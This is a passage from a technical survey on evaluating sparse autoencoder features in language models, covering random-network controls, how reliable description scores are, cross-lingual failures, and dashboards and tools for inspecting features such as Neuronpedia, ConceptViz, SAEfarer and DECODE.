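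In the examples Heap and colleagues print from random networks, the features respond to single tokens such as "trainers", "small" or "Fest". The explainer sometimes missed even these single-token patterns. It described one feature, which was active on "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", as being about people or entities with authority over something.

Heap and colleagues measured how much a feature depends on single tokens by calculating each token's share of the feature's total activation across its activating examples, then taking the entropy of those shares. A feature that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is split evenly across eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models but tended to stay lower in the random ones.

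The control with random input vectors had the highest entropy and the worst descriptions, so high entropy alone is not a good sign. Only the trained model had features with both high entropy and a high description score. These features respond to many different words that have something in common, as we would expect if they represented abstract concepts.

The result led to some debate about whether SAEs work. In one online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter blamed the evaluation methods and was willing to bet that features from random networks are much worse than those from real models. Another pointed out that Anthropic had already trained an SAE on a random one-layer model in 2023 and found many single-token features, but could not make much sense of the rest. Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that SAEs find more in trained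 models, and claim only that average description scores don't show it.

Comparisons with a list of expected concepts, as in the chess and protein studies, have separated trained from random models much better.

### High scores for partly random SAEs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. They tried three versions:

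- **Frozen decoder.** Each feature's direction stays at its random starting value.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine what activates each feature stay random. The SAE can learn only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

On Gemma-2-2B, features from the soft-frozen version had an average description score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. The score was the scorer's accuracy on 100 texts per feature, half of which activated the feature.

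The soft-frozen SAE can still learn a lot, so this is less alarming than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can also reach a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to the start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, where random directions are nearly at right angles to each other, 0.6 is a close match. The encoder can also learn freely, and the description score depends only on when a feature is active.

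The frozen encoder, a stricter test, did much worse, with only about 30% of its features having a description score above 0.7. In a comparison using another SAE design, the frozen encoder explained 60% of the variance in the model's activations and the frozen decoder explained 58%, while an ordinary SAE explained 85%. Training clearly improves an SAE, although the average description score may hardly reflect the improvement. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general.

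A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can explain most of the variance in activations and still miss the rare feature someone is looking for. One simulation generated activations from 3,200 known features, some of which were active much more often than others. All four SAE designs tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

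Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds is another way to detect a poor SAE. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small model that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, when the SAEs agreed no better than sets of random directions would. After more than 1,000 epochs, their average similarity reached 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random level. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports similar cases where reconstruction seemed to have converged but similarity was within 1.5% of the random level. This comparison tests the SAE rather than the underlying model, since single-token features from a random network would probably reappear with every seed too.

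### Settings that change the scores

Researchers also use average description scores to decide which SAE design is best. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* compared three designs while varying the source of the texts, the random sample of activating examples, the explainer, and the wording of the description. It used two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, with a target of about 250 features per experiment.

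Together, the four settings accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE design did, for every test and both models. For simulation on Pythia, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the source of the texts accounted for 50%.

The team measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares the variance between features with the variance in one feature's score when a setting changes:

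$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

If the variance between features is 0.03 and the variance within a feature is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which counts as good. An ICC below 0.5 is poor. The estimate can be slightly negative when the scores are essentially noise. Each cell in the table gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
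|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random sample | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

The ten features with the best simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the ten best on C4 less than two random lists would. Some variation between text sources is legitimate, since a feature for code comments should behave differently on Wikipedia. But that can't explain this result, because the Pile and C4 are both collections of general text.

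Fuzzing scores changed a lot even when only the description's wording changed. This is surprising, because fuzzing had agreed best with people's ratings in the earlier study of 81 descriptions. That study used one wording per description, so it couldn't have revealed the problem.

Most of this instability doesn't show up in averages. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text sources, while the scores of individual features changed. This is a particular problem for a feature check because it usually depends on a few units, not on the average of hundreds.

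The team tested only one scorer and one layer of each model, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere. Their method also can't detect a leak such as the mark count because, as Chen notes, a cue present under every setting adds no variance.

Other SAE benchmarks have similar problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audits the measures in SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs, and advises against using two of them.

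### Descriptions that fail on unfamiliar text

A description can also be accurate for the texts that the explainer saw and wrong for others. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) was an early warning about this problem. The sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT seemed to share a consistent pattern, but the pattern was illusory, partly because common text collections cover only a narrow range of possible English sentences. The researchers recommended testing on several datasets.

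Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether descriptions hold across languages. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert between them without changing a word. Karne took 300 English sentences with professional translations into Russian and Serbian, and had native speakers check paraphrases of them.

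Karne next looked for features in Gemma-3-27B that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and kept those whose Neuronpedia descriptions named their content, such as "political leaders". Each time one of these features was inactive on another version of the same sentence, Karne counted a miss. The table gives the miss rates at four of the model's 62 layers.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
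|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average for the two Serbian alphabets was 30.1%, about four times the English rate but only twice the Russian rate. The feature selection also favored English and Russian, because every feature had already been active on a sentence in each language. Karne therefore treats the gaps between languages as upper bounds.

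The comparison between the two alphabets is fairer, since neither was used in the selection. At layer 53, the features failed to activate on Cyrillic text 1.35 times as often as on Latin text. For example, a feature described as "Olympic athletes" was active on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version.

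The model may have understood the sentences despite these misses. Karne recorded activity only at the last token, so a feature that was active only earlier in the sentence counted as a miss. A more general feature may also have been active in place of the expected one. But someone who used the "Olympic athletes" feature in the same way to find such texts would miss some of them, and couldn't tell this from the description.

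Karne suspects that rare kinds of text are the problem. English accounts for 40–45% of the pages in a large public crawl of the web, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%. The miss rates rise in the same order, but the study didn't directly test whether rarity is the cause.

### One description for many features

If a team expects a model to have a feature for plural nouns and finds one with that description, it may be one of dozens. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) looked at 722 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had described by hand. The experts used only 235 different descriptions, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. They described 101 features in 18 layers as "plural nouns", but in their notes they recorded differences that the description leaves out, such as activity in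 algebra, in scientific texts or in several languages.

McCann also calculated how much uncertainty remains about which feature someone means after reading its description:

$$H(F \mid A) = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

*N* is the number of features, and *n<sub>a</sub>* is the number that share description *a*. Identifying one of 722 features takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits. A reader who has the description still lacks 2.85 bits on average, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features. The description "plural nouns", which 101 features share, contributes (101/722) × log₂ 101 ≈ 0.93 bits, about a third of the missing information.

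Most of the common descriptions in this collection are about grammar, so the experts seem to have concentrated on closely related features. Descriptions of randomly chosen features would probably overlap less. McCann expects automatic descriptions to overlap even more, but hasn't measured this. Some overlap may be harmless, because a model can carry the same information through several layers.

Detection, fuzzing and simulation can't reveal the overlap, because they test each feature separately. All 101 features could score highly with the description "plural nouns". This hardly matters if the team only wants to know whether the model represents plurals. But if the team switches off one of these features and the model's answers stay the same, it can't conclude that the model doesn't use plurals, because up to 100 other features may still represent them.

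### Controls for description scores

The table lists five controls that can catch these problems.

| Control | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled descriptions | Score each feature with another feature's description | The score hardly falls |
| Description-free rules | Score simple rules that use only the marks, positions or order of the items | A rule does as well as the scorer |
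| Random models | Repeat the analysis on a copy of the model with random weights | The copy scores about as well |
| Near misses | Use texts that activate similar features as the wrong answers | The score falls to chance |
| New domains | Test the same content in other datasets, styles or languages | The feature is inactive |

Chen combines the first two controls into one requirement. Let *S*<sub>rule</sub> be the best score that any of the chosen rules gets on the same items. Then the score counts as evidence for the description only if

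$$\text{score(real)} > S_{\text{rule}} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{score(shuffled)} \le S_{\text{rule}}$$

The fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia fail because their score of 0.838 is below the best rule's 0.969. Jev's scores on the cleaner passages pass because 0.331 is above the 0.015 for the best fixed position, which is just above the 0.013 for shuffled descriptions. The requirement tests only the listed rules, so it can miss a leak that nobody thought of.

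Training an SAE on a random model takes about as much compute as training the original SAE, so a team may want to start by checking the entropy of the tokens that activate the matching feature. If a feature for "legal citations" activates only on the token "v.", a random model could probably have produced it. If it also activates on case numbers and the names of law reports, that explanation is much less likely.

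A shuffled description is usually about something completely different, so even a vague one such as "snippets of code" will beat it. Near misses are harder. McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares a feature *f* with *k* others that are often active on the same texts:

$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} \Pr\big[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big]$$

For each similar feature *g*, *t*<sup>+</sup> is a text that activates *f* but not *g*, and *t*<sup>−</sup> is a text that activates *g* but not *f*. *J* is the scorer's probability that *f* is active, based on the description. If *g* responds to "while" loops, the description "snippets of code" fits both texts equally well and scores about 0.5, but "for loop" should score close to 1. With eight similar features and four pairs of texts for each, this takes roughly 32 times as much computation as one detection score. McCann hasn't yet tried this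 method with a real scorer.

McCann also suggests dividing each score by the number of features with the same description. This takes almost no work, but an explainer could improve its scores just by varying its wording, because "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different descriptions.

All of these comparisons need repeated samples. The team behind *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends at least checking that the ICC is 0.5 or higher, and that the overlap between lists of top features is at least twice what chance would give. If one sample has a low ICC, averaging over *n* samples gives a reliability of

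$$\frac{n \times ICC}{1 + (n-1) \times ICC}$$

The intraclass correlation (ICC) for detection scores on Pythia was 0.18, so it would take an average of 5 samples to reach a reliability of 0.5 and 14 to reach 0.75. The ICC for simulation scores was about zero, so averaging more samples wouldn't help.

When a model is used in a new domain, the most useful test texts are the kind it will process there. If a hospital's notes are in Serbian, a feature described from English web pages needs testing on Serbian notes, in whichever alphabet the doctors use. If nobody has run that test, it's safer to state the limit in the description, for example "diseases and conditions, tested in English only".

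## Interactive interfaces for inspecting features

Description scores can be misleading, so someone eventually has to look at the feature itself. They usually use a dashboard, a web page that collects the evidence about one feature and lets them run small experiments on it.

### The parts of a dashboard

| Part | Question it helps to answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | What does the feature respond to? | They usually show only the strongest responses |
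| Activation histogram and density | How often and how strongly does it respond? | They show nothing about meaning |
| Promoted and suppressed tokens | Which words does it make more or less likely? | They leave out effects that pass through later layers |
| Live test box | Does it respond to new text as expected? | It tests only what the user thinks of typing |
| Steering control | What changes in the output when someone turns it up or down? | A strong push may have effects that never occur in normal use |

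Neuronpedia's dashboard for one feature of Llama 3.1 8B shows how the parts work together. Two language models described the feature, one as just "lens" and the other as responding to camera terms, mostly "lens" but also words such as "aperture" and "focal". The four tokens that the feature promotes most are all forms of "lens", with scores from 0.09 to 0.12. The next six all score 0.07 and include "lush" and ".ArrayList", so they are probably noise. The ten suppressed tokens all score −0.06 and have no obvious theme.

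These lists support "lens" but don't show whether "aperture" fits. The dashboard listed no activating examples for this feature, so a reader would have to run sentences about apertures through the model to choose between the two descriptions.

The "lens" feature has a density of 0.004%, which means it is active on one token in 25,000. Readers can use a feature's density to estimate how much of its activity the top examples leave out. For a comparable set of SAEs, Neuronpedia collected activations on 36,864 texts of 128 tokens each, according to Li and colleagues. In a sample of that size, the "lens" feature would be active on about 190 tokens, few enough for a patient reader to look at them all. A feature with a density of 1% would be active on about 47,000 tokens, so the top 20 examples would cover only 0.04% of its activity.

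### From image atlases to Neuronpedia

The early interfaces were for image models. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI and Google published activation atlases, which map what a layer represents. They recorded activations from a million images, arranged them in two dimensions with similar ones close together, and drew a picture for the average activation in each grid cell, as Google Research's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* explains. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* describes a shortcut they found this way, in which the model treated noodles as evidence for a wok rather than a frying pan. Adding noodles to the corner of a picture fooled the model 45% of the time. A year later, OpenAI's *Microscope* gave every neuron in several vision models its own link, so that anyone could check a claim such as "this neuron detects cars". Anthropic then made dashboards for SAE features,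 and Neuronpedia adopted an open-source reproduction of those dashboards.

Johnny Lin created Neuronpedia in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. Lin (2025) writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that it was once a game in which players wrote descriptions of neurons. Players submitted more than 10,000 descriptions, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 the project dropped the game to focus on tools for researchers.

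Neuronpedia holds more than five terabytes of activations, descriptions and other data, for models as large as Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Users can read dashboards, steer a model, trace how features influence one another on a prompt, and use the same functions from their own programs. In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, another 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million descriptions from the community.

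Users can search more than 50 million features by comparing a phrase with the features' descriptions, or by running a text through the model and listing the features that are most active on it. The second method also finds features with bad descriptions. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a feature that Neuronpedia described as third-person singular verbs, although the word "Hates" in film titles activated it. Someone searching the descriptions for film titles would probably miss this feature, but running a few such titles through the model should find it.

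### A session in ConceptViz

Neuronpedia users decide which functions to use and when, whereas ConceptViz arranges similar functions into a sequence that starts with a concept and ends with a tested feature. ConceptViz covers 26 layers of Gemma-2-2b with 16,384 SAE features each, or about 426,000 in total. Li and colleagues describe a session in which an expert looked for features related to plants.

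The expert typed "plant", and ConceptViz computed the similarity between this query and every feature's description. GPT-4o suggested a longer query, "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture". The longer query matched the descriptions more closely, so the expert used it. The longer query also excluded other meanings of "plant", such as a factory.

The next step was to choose a layer. ConceptViz takes the 10, 100 and 1,000 features that best match the query and counts how many come from each layer. It ranks the layers on each of the three counts and averages the ranks:

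$$\text{average rank} = \frac{r_{10} + r_{100} + r_{1000}}{3}$$

A layer that ranks second, second and third has an average rank of 2.33, which beats the average of 3 for a layer that ranks first, fourth and fourth, even though the latter has more of the ten best matches. For plants, the early layers did best, and the expert chose layer 4.

ConceptViz then showed the layer's features as a map, with similar descriptions close together and the matches highlighted. The expert zoomed in from a large scientific region to an environmental cluster and picked feature 983, described as "references to plants and plant-related topics". The feature promoted tokens including "plant", "plants" and "planted".

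The most useful view at this point was a chart that compares the description with the feature's behaviour. It ranks a sample of texts by how strongly they activate the feature and by how similar they are to the description. If the description is good, the two rankings should roughly agree. One text ranked high for activation but low for similarity. When the expert opened it, the "plant" in it was a factory. The feature therefore responded at least partly to the word itself, which the description didn't mention.

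The expert then tested the feature on new sentences containing "plant", and steered the model as it continued a sentence about walking into a beautiful garden. The model wrote more about plants when the expert turned the feature up, and about the surroundings and the visitor's emotions when the expert turned it down. The expert concluded that the feature represents both the word and its botanical meaning.

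The factory text is good evidence for the first half of that conclusion. The evidence for the second half is weaker, because any mention of plants in a garden will be botanical. Better tests would have been to steer a sentence about a factory, or to check whether the feature responds to "fern" or "oak" in a text without the word "plant".

In a second session, an expert looked for superheroes and found feature 6610, which was active on superhero names. Another feature, 9638, was active on Harry Potter but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The expert concluded that 9638 was specific to entertainment franchises and that 6610 represented heroes in general. The conclusion about 6610 depends on whether it is also active on Hercules, but the account of the session includes only tests of 6610 on superheroes.

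### The ConceptViz user study

Li and colleagues recruited 12 computer science students who had done some research on language models, including three who had worked on explainability. Each student spent 20 minutes learning the system, 20 minutes finding the one feature most relevant to "negative emotions", and 20 minutes exploring a concept of their own choice. They then spent a final 20 minutes on a questionnaire and an interview.

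The students rated ten statements from 1 to 5. The averages for the six parts of the interface were between 4.42 and 4.58. Averages across the whole questionnaire ranged from 4.33, for how easy the system was to learn, to 4.67. In the interviews, one student said that steering sometimes took several attempts to produce anything meaningful, and that the map didn't always separate features that matched the query from the rest.

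These ratings show that the students liked ConceptViz, but the students didn't compare it with an alternative such as Neuronpedia or a plain list of search results. Li and colleagues also don't report how many students found a suitable feature for "negative emotions", or whether they agreed on one. In the free exploration, students tried to find and validate at least one meaningful feature, and they judged their own success. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people new to SAEs might find the system harder, and that guided tasks are simpler than real research.

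### Starting from the model's errors

ConceptViz can only look for concepts that the user names. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for text classifiers that starts from the model's mistakes instead. In the paper's main example, the classifier sorts news articles into world, sports, business and science/technology, and the SAE has 6,144 features.

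In SAEfarer, the user picks a predicted label and a true label, such as "business" and "science/technology". For each feature, the tool calculates what share of the articles that activate it have that combination of labels, and it lists the features with the highest shares first. The user can also rank features by their overall error rate, or by how often the model predicts a particular class.

Suppose a feature is active on 200 articles, and 30 of them are technology articles that the model labelled as business. The feature's score is 15%. If 2% of all articles are mislabelled this way, the mistake is 7.5 times as common when the feature is active. But a feature that is active on just two articles, one of them mislabelled this way, would score 50% and rank higher, so users also need to check how often a feature is active, which SAEfarer shows in the same table.

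Kerrigan and colleagues point out that the ranking shows correlation, not cause. A feature for company names might rank high only because articles about technology companies are hard to classify. The ranking also doesn't account for how strongly a feature is active, so a weak activation counts as much as a strong one.

Five PhD students who study interpretability or explainability tried SAEfarer in two-hour video calls. After some training and practice questions, they had 30 minutes to explore the news classifier. They then rated SAEfarer on a standard usability questionnaire. Scores ranged from 70 to 90 out of 100, with an average of 79, which counts as "good".

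The students' complaints were more informative than the scores. SAEfarer showed only a few words around each active token, but the students wanted to read whole articles. Without the full text, they often couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake or the article had the wrong label. When a user pasted an excerpt into the test box, the feature also might not respond as it had before, because a token's activation depends on the rest of the article.

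Most of the students wanted to see all the features that are active on a given text. Three were interested in groups of related features, such as those that are often active together. One wanted to know which groups are associated with errors. A tool that ranks features separately can miss a mistake that occurs only when two of them are active at once, much as the "ox" classifier was most easily fooled when several spurious features appeared together.

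Some of the students also doubted the SAE, because many of its features made no sense or didn't behave as expected in their tests. One said the tool "will be limited by the quality of the SAEs". Kerrigan and colleagues agree that they could train better ones. Until they do, a user who can't make sense of a feature won't know whether the classifier has learned something strange or the SAE has failed to separate the classifier's features.

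### Starting from a list of concepts

Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, start from examples that people have already labelled with concepts, and don't need an SAE. Their dashboard gives each pair of neuron and concept two scores. Saliency is the normalised mutual information *I* between the neuron's activations and the concept's labels. It is 0 if knowing one reveals nothing about the other, and at most 1. Unlike a correlation, it also picks up relationships that don't follow a straight line. Selectivity is the concept's share of the neuron's total saliency:

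$$\text{selectivity}(i, j) = \frac{I(a_i, b_j)}{\sum_{c} I(a_i, b_c)}$$

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is the list of neuron *i*'s activations and *b<sub>j</sub>* is the list of labels for concept *j*. If a neuron has a saliency of 0.3 for heart failure and 0.1 for each of two other diseases, its selectivity for heart failure is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the set of concepts also included two more diseases with a saliency of 0.1 each, the selectivity would fall to 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43, although the neuron hasn't changed. Selectivity is therefore comparable only between neurons scored against the same set of concepts.

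By default, the dashboard hides pairs that could easily be due to chance. To find these, it repeatedly shuffles which patient each set of labels belongs to, recomputes the scores, and counts how often the shuffled data score at least as well as the real data. It also corrects for the large number of pairs.

Knauer and colleagues tried this on TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, using records of emergency department visits. The concepts were disease codes, and less than 1% of the neurons were significantly salient and selective for any of them. When the model predicted deaths in hospital, one of the best matches was a neuron for diseases of the circulatory system, which a doctor would probably expect. When it predicted transfers to intensive care, the best matches included a neuron for depressive episodes. There may be a good medical reason for this, or the code may be a proxy for something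 else. The scores don't show whether a neuron raises or lowers the predicted risk, or whether it affects the prediction at all.

*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that also starts from a list of concepts, but uses it to select SAE features by their descriptions. Given a list such as THINGSplus, which has 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, the tool retrieves the Gemma-2-2b features whose descriptions have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a concept. Users can then see whether the features are grouped in the same way as the concepts, for example whether food and animals are separate.

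Most tools show groups of similar features on a flat map, but compressing thousands of dimensions into two can separate close neighbours. Yan and colleagues found two features about music albums that were each other's nearest neighbours in the original space but not on the map. They added a second view, which covers the features with overlapping balls and draws a line between any two balls that share a feature. One ball contained features for sugar, honey and bees, which makes sense as a border between food and animals.

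The descriptions remain a weak point. A search for "fox" returned features about Fox News in layer after layer. A person notices this immediately, but an automatic count of the animal concepts in each layer would include those features.

### Mapping the whole feature set

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents Concept Explorer, a tool for people who want to see the main groups of features, which features are unusual, and how the groups relate. Users don't need to start with a particular concept or error. The tool arranged 36,864 SAE features from SmolLM2, a small language model, in a map with several levels. The top level shows a few representative features, and selecting one opens the region of similar features below it. Within a large group of punctuation features, for example, Marcílio-Jr and Eler found one that specialised in dashes and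 list markers.

This could help an auditor find features that nobody expected. However, the map shows how similar the descriptions are, not how similarly the features behave, so a feature that seems isolated may just have an oddly worded description.

One group on the map seems to contain such an error. Marcílio-Jr and Eler put double angle brackets around the tokens that had activated a feature, to point them out to the explainer. Several descriptions mention the brackets as if they were part of the text, and the group includes "placeholder markers" that consist only of these brackets. The markers probably came from the prompt, so they likely reflect the explainer's instructions rather than something SmolLM2 learned.

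Neither of these two map tools has a published user study, and nor does ConceptTracer. Their papers show what the developers found with them.

### Why top examples are so convincing

A dashboard usually opens with a description of the feature and the examples that activate it most. A language model wrote the description from those same examples, so the two will nearly always seem to agree. Neuronpedia's developers wrote in *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* that such examples "can be misleading" and gave this as the reason for the live test box.

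In the news classifier, the strongest examples for one feature were all about nuclear weapons, but its weaker ones were about troops, threats and international conflict in general. Another feature seemed to detect the Space Shuttle, but at lower activations it also responded to "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space. Kerrigan and colleagues note that weak activations tend to be noisier and matter less, so these examples don't make "Space Shuttle" a bad description. However, someone using the feature to count articles about spacecraft would need to set an activation threshold.

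*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) measured this effect for many features with an odd-one-out task, in which the judge must find the text that doesn't activate the feature. Accuracy was up to 20% higher when the other texts came from the top tenth of the feature's activations than when they came from the bottom tenth. For the clearest features, accuracy stayed above 75% even with the weakest examples. Top examples are therefore most likely to mislead people about only moderately clear features, and they don't show on their own which features those are.

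SAEfarer lets users choose which range of activations to see. ConceptViz samples texts from the whole range, and its chart draws attention to those that don't fit the description. However, the chart relies on the similarity between text embeddings, which agreed poorly with people's ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study. Some texts will stand out because of the embedding model's mistakes, so the user has to read them.

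A test box helps only if the user types something that could prove the description wrong. Neuronpedia's announcement demonstrates the box on a feature that seems to be about Star Wars. The developers typed a sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine, and the feature was active on both names. That result fits "Star Wars", "science fiction" and "names of film characters" equally well. A sentence about Captain Kirk or Harry Potter would have been more informative.

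A simple safeguard is to write down, before looking at any results, a few sentences that should activate the feature and a few near misses that shouldn't. Sentences that unexpectedly fail to activate the feature can show that its description is too broad, as with the "Hates" feature, which ordinary sentences with third-person verbs didn't activate. Near misses that do activate the feature can show that the description is too narrow. None of these interfaces requires users to do this, and nobody has tested whether it would change their conclusions.

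Two studies at the MIT Media Lab come closer to measuring whether an interface helps people understand a model correctly. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), participants designed a chatbot by writing its instructions, then saw a chart of its personality as predicted from the model's activations. They misjudged 11 of 15 personality traits, and the chart increased their trust but didn't change how they revised their designs. Designers of feature dashboards could easily mistake this kind of trust for evidence that a tool works. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), by the same team, found that updating the display during a conversation made users better at judging how the chatbot's behaviour was drifting. Both studies were about a chatbot's personality, and no similar study has yet tested whether people identify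 SAE features correctly.

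## Dividing the work between people and automation

Reading one feature's dashboard takes a minute or more, and an SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so a full check needs automation. The table shows how much of each step the audits and tools described so far have automated.

| Step | Automatic | Assisted | Still manual | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing expected features | Nothing | Taxonomies and professional rules supply a first list | Stating what is valid and what is spurious | People wrote the phrase lists for the "ox" and melanoma audits |
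| Finding candidates | Ranking units by activation, relevance or similarity to a phrase | Maps and searches narrow down where to look | Recognising features that nobody listed | Researchers found the palm trees and watermarks by looking at examples |
| Describing | Writing and scoring descriptions | Comparing several descriptions of one feature | Noticing patterns that every explainer missed | Language models' descriptions scored about as well as a person's |
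| Matching | Comparing embeddings, asking a judge model | A shortlist for someone to read | Rejecting false matches | A search for "fox" returned features about Fox News |
| Judging validity | Nothing | Sorting cases by overlap, measuring a concept's effect | Deciding whether the evidence is a good reason | A dermatologist accepted surrounding skin but not photographic artifacts |
| Deciding what to do | Nothing | Failure categories that suggest a remedy | Choosing to prune, retrain or reject the model | Retraining the melanoma model worked much better than pruning it |

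A language model could draft answers for the steps marked "nothing", but none of these audits used one to make the decision. Even the automatic steps need some supervision, since description scores can be misleading.

### Spreading a few judgments over 16,384 features

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that brings people back into describing features. It helps experts decide which descriptions to trust and find out what went wrong with the others. The tool doesn't address whether the model should be using a feature.

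The researchers applied it to all 16,384 features of an SAE trained on layer 31 of Gemma-2-9b. Three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each described every feature. Each description got a score for detection, fuzzing and embedding similarity, so every feature has nine scores.

DECODE also measures how far the explainers agree. It splits the descriptions into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. With *N* explainers, *E<sub>k</sub>* for the number of them that contributed to group *k*, and *p<sub>e</sub>* for the number of phrases that explainer *e* wrote, the consensus score is

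$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \frac{E_k - 1}{N - 1}\sum_{(e,j)\in k}\frac{1}{p_e}$$

Suppose the first explainer writes "mathematics" and "calculus", the second writes only "mathematical terms", and the third writes "maths" and "exam questions". "Mathematics", "mathematical terms" and "maths" form one group, with weights of ½, 1 and ½. All three explainers contributed to the group, so it counts fully and adds 2. The other two phrases match no others and add nothing. The consensus is 2/3 ≈ 0.67.

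Experts then work through three stages:

1. **Structural soundness.** The expert compares pairs of features with similar decoder directions, to see whether they split one concept arbitrarily.
2. **Explanation adequacy.** The expert reads a feature's activating examples and judges whether the descriptions fit them.
3. **Failure attribution.** If the descriptions don't fit, the expert decides whether the explainers missed a pattern or the feature has none.

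Nobody can label every feature, so a classifier learns from the expert's labels and labels the rest. Kim and colleagues choose what the expert should label with a method they call *active seeding*. At first, DECODE groups the features (or pairs) by their statistics and offers the most typical one from each group, 20 in the first two stages and 30 in the third. Next, it offers the cases where the classifier's confidence is lowest. Finally, it offers cases where the classifier's confidence is high but two other kinds of classifier disagree with it. A chart of how many predictions each new label changes helps the expert decide when to move on.

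In the second and third stages, the classifier uses 11 numbers per feature, such as description scores, consensus and activation statistics. It doesn't take the examples as input, so it can't distinguish between different failures that produce similar numbers.

### What three experts found

Three interpretability researchers each tried DECODE in a three-hour session. They spent about two hours labelling and made 138, 167 and 168 judgments. Each researcher assigned a final category by hand to between 85 and 106 features, about one in every 155 to 193 features in the SAE. The last three columns show each researcher's totals after the classifier had labelled the remaining features.

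| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept without a clear boundary | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Well-explained | The descriptions fit the examples | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | The explainers missed a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The explainers missed a shared topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
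| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

In one case of incoherent splitting, feature 13143 was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state". Feature 13256 was active only on "state". Each feature's description was accurate, so no score for a single feature would have revealed the problem. The expert noticed it by reading the two sets of examples side by side.

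This is much like the absorption of "short". By default, DECODE shows an expert a pair of features only if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions is at least 0.40. It would have shown the pair in the toy example of absorption, whose directions are 45 degrees apart and so have a similarity of 0.71. DECODE treats less similar pairs as sound, and no expert looks at them.

Description scores had little influence on the experts. One ignored them, thinking they reflected how ambiguous the examples were rather than how good the description was. Another said they hardly affected any decision. The third used them to confirm that descriptions were good, but never changed a judgment because of them.

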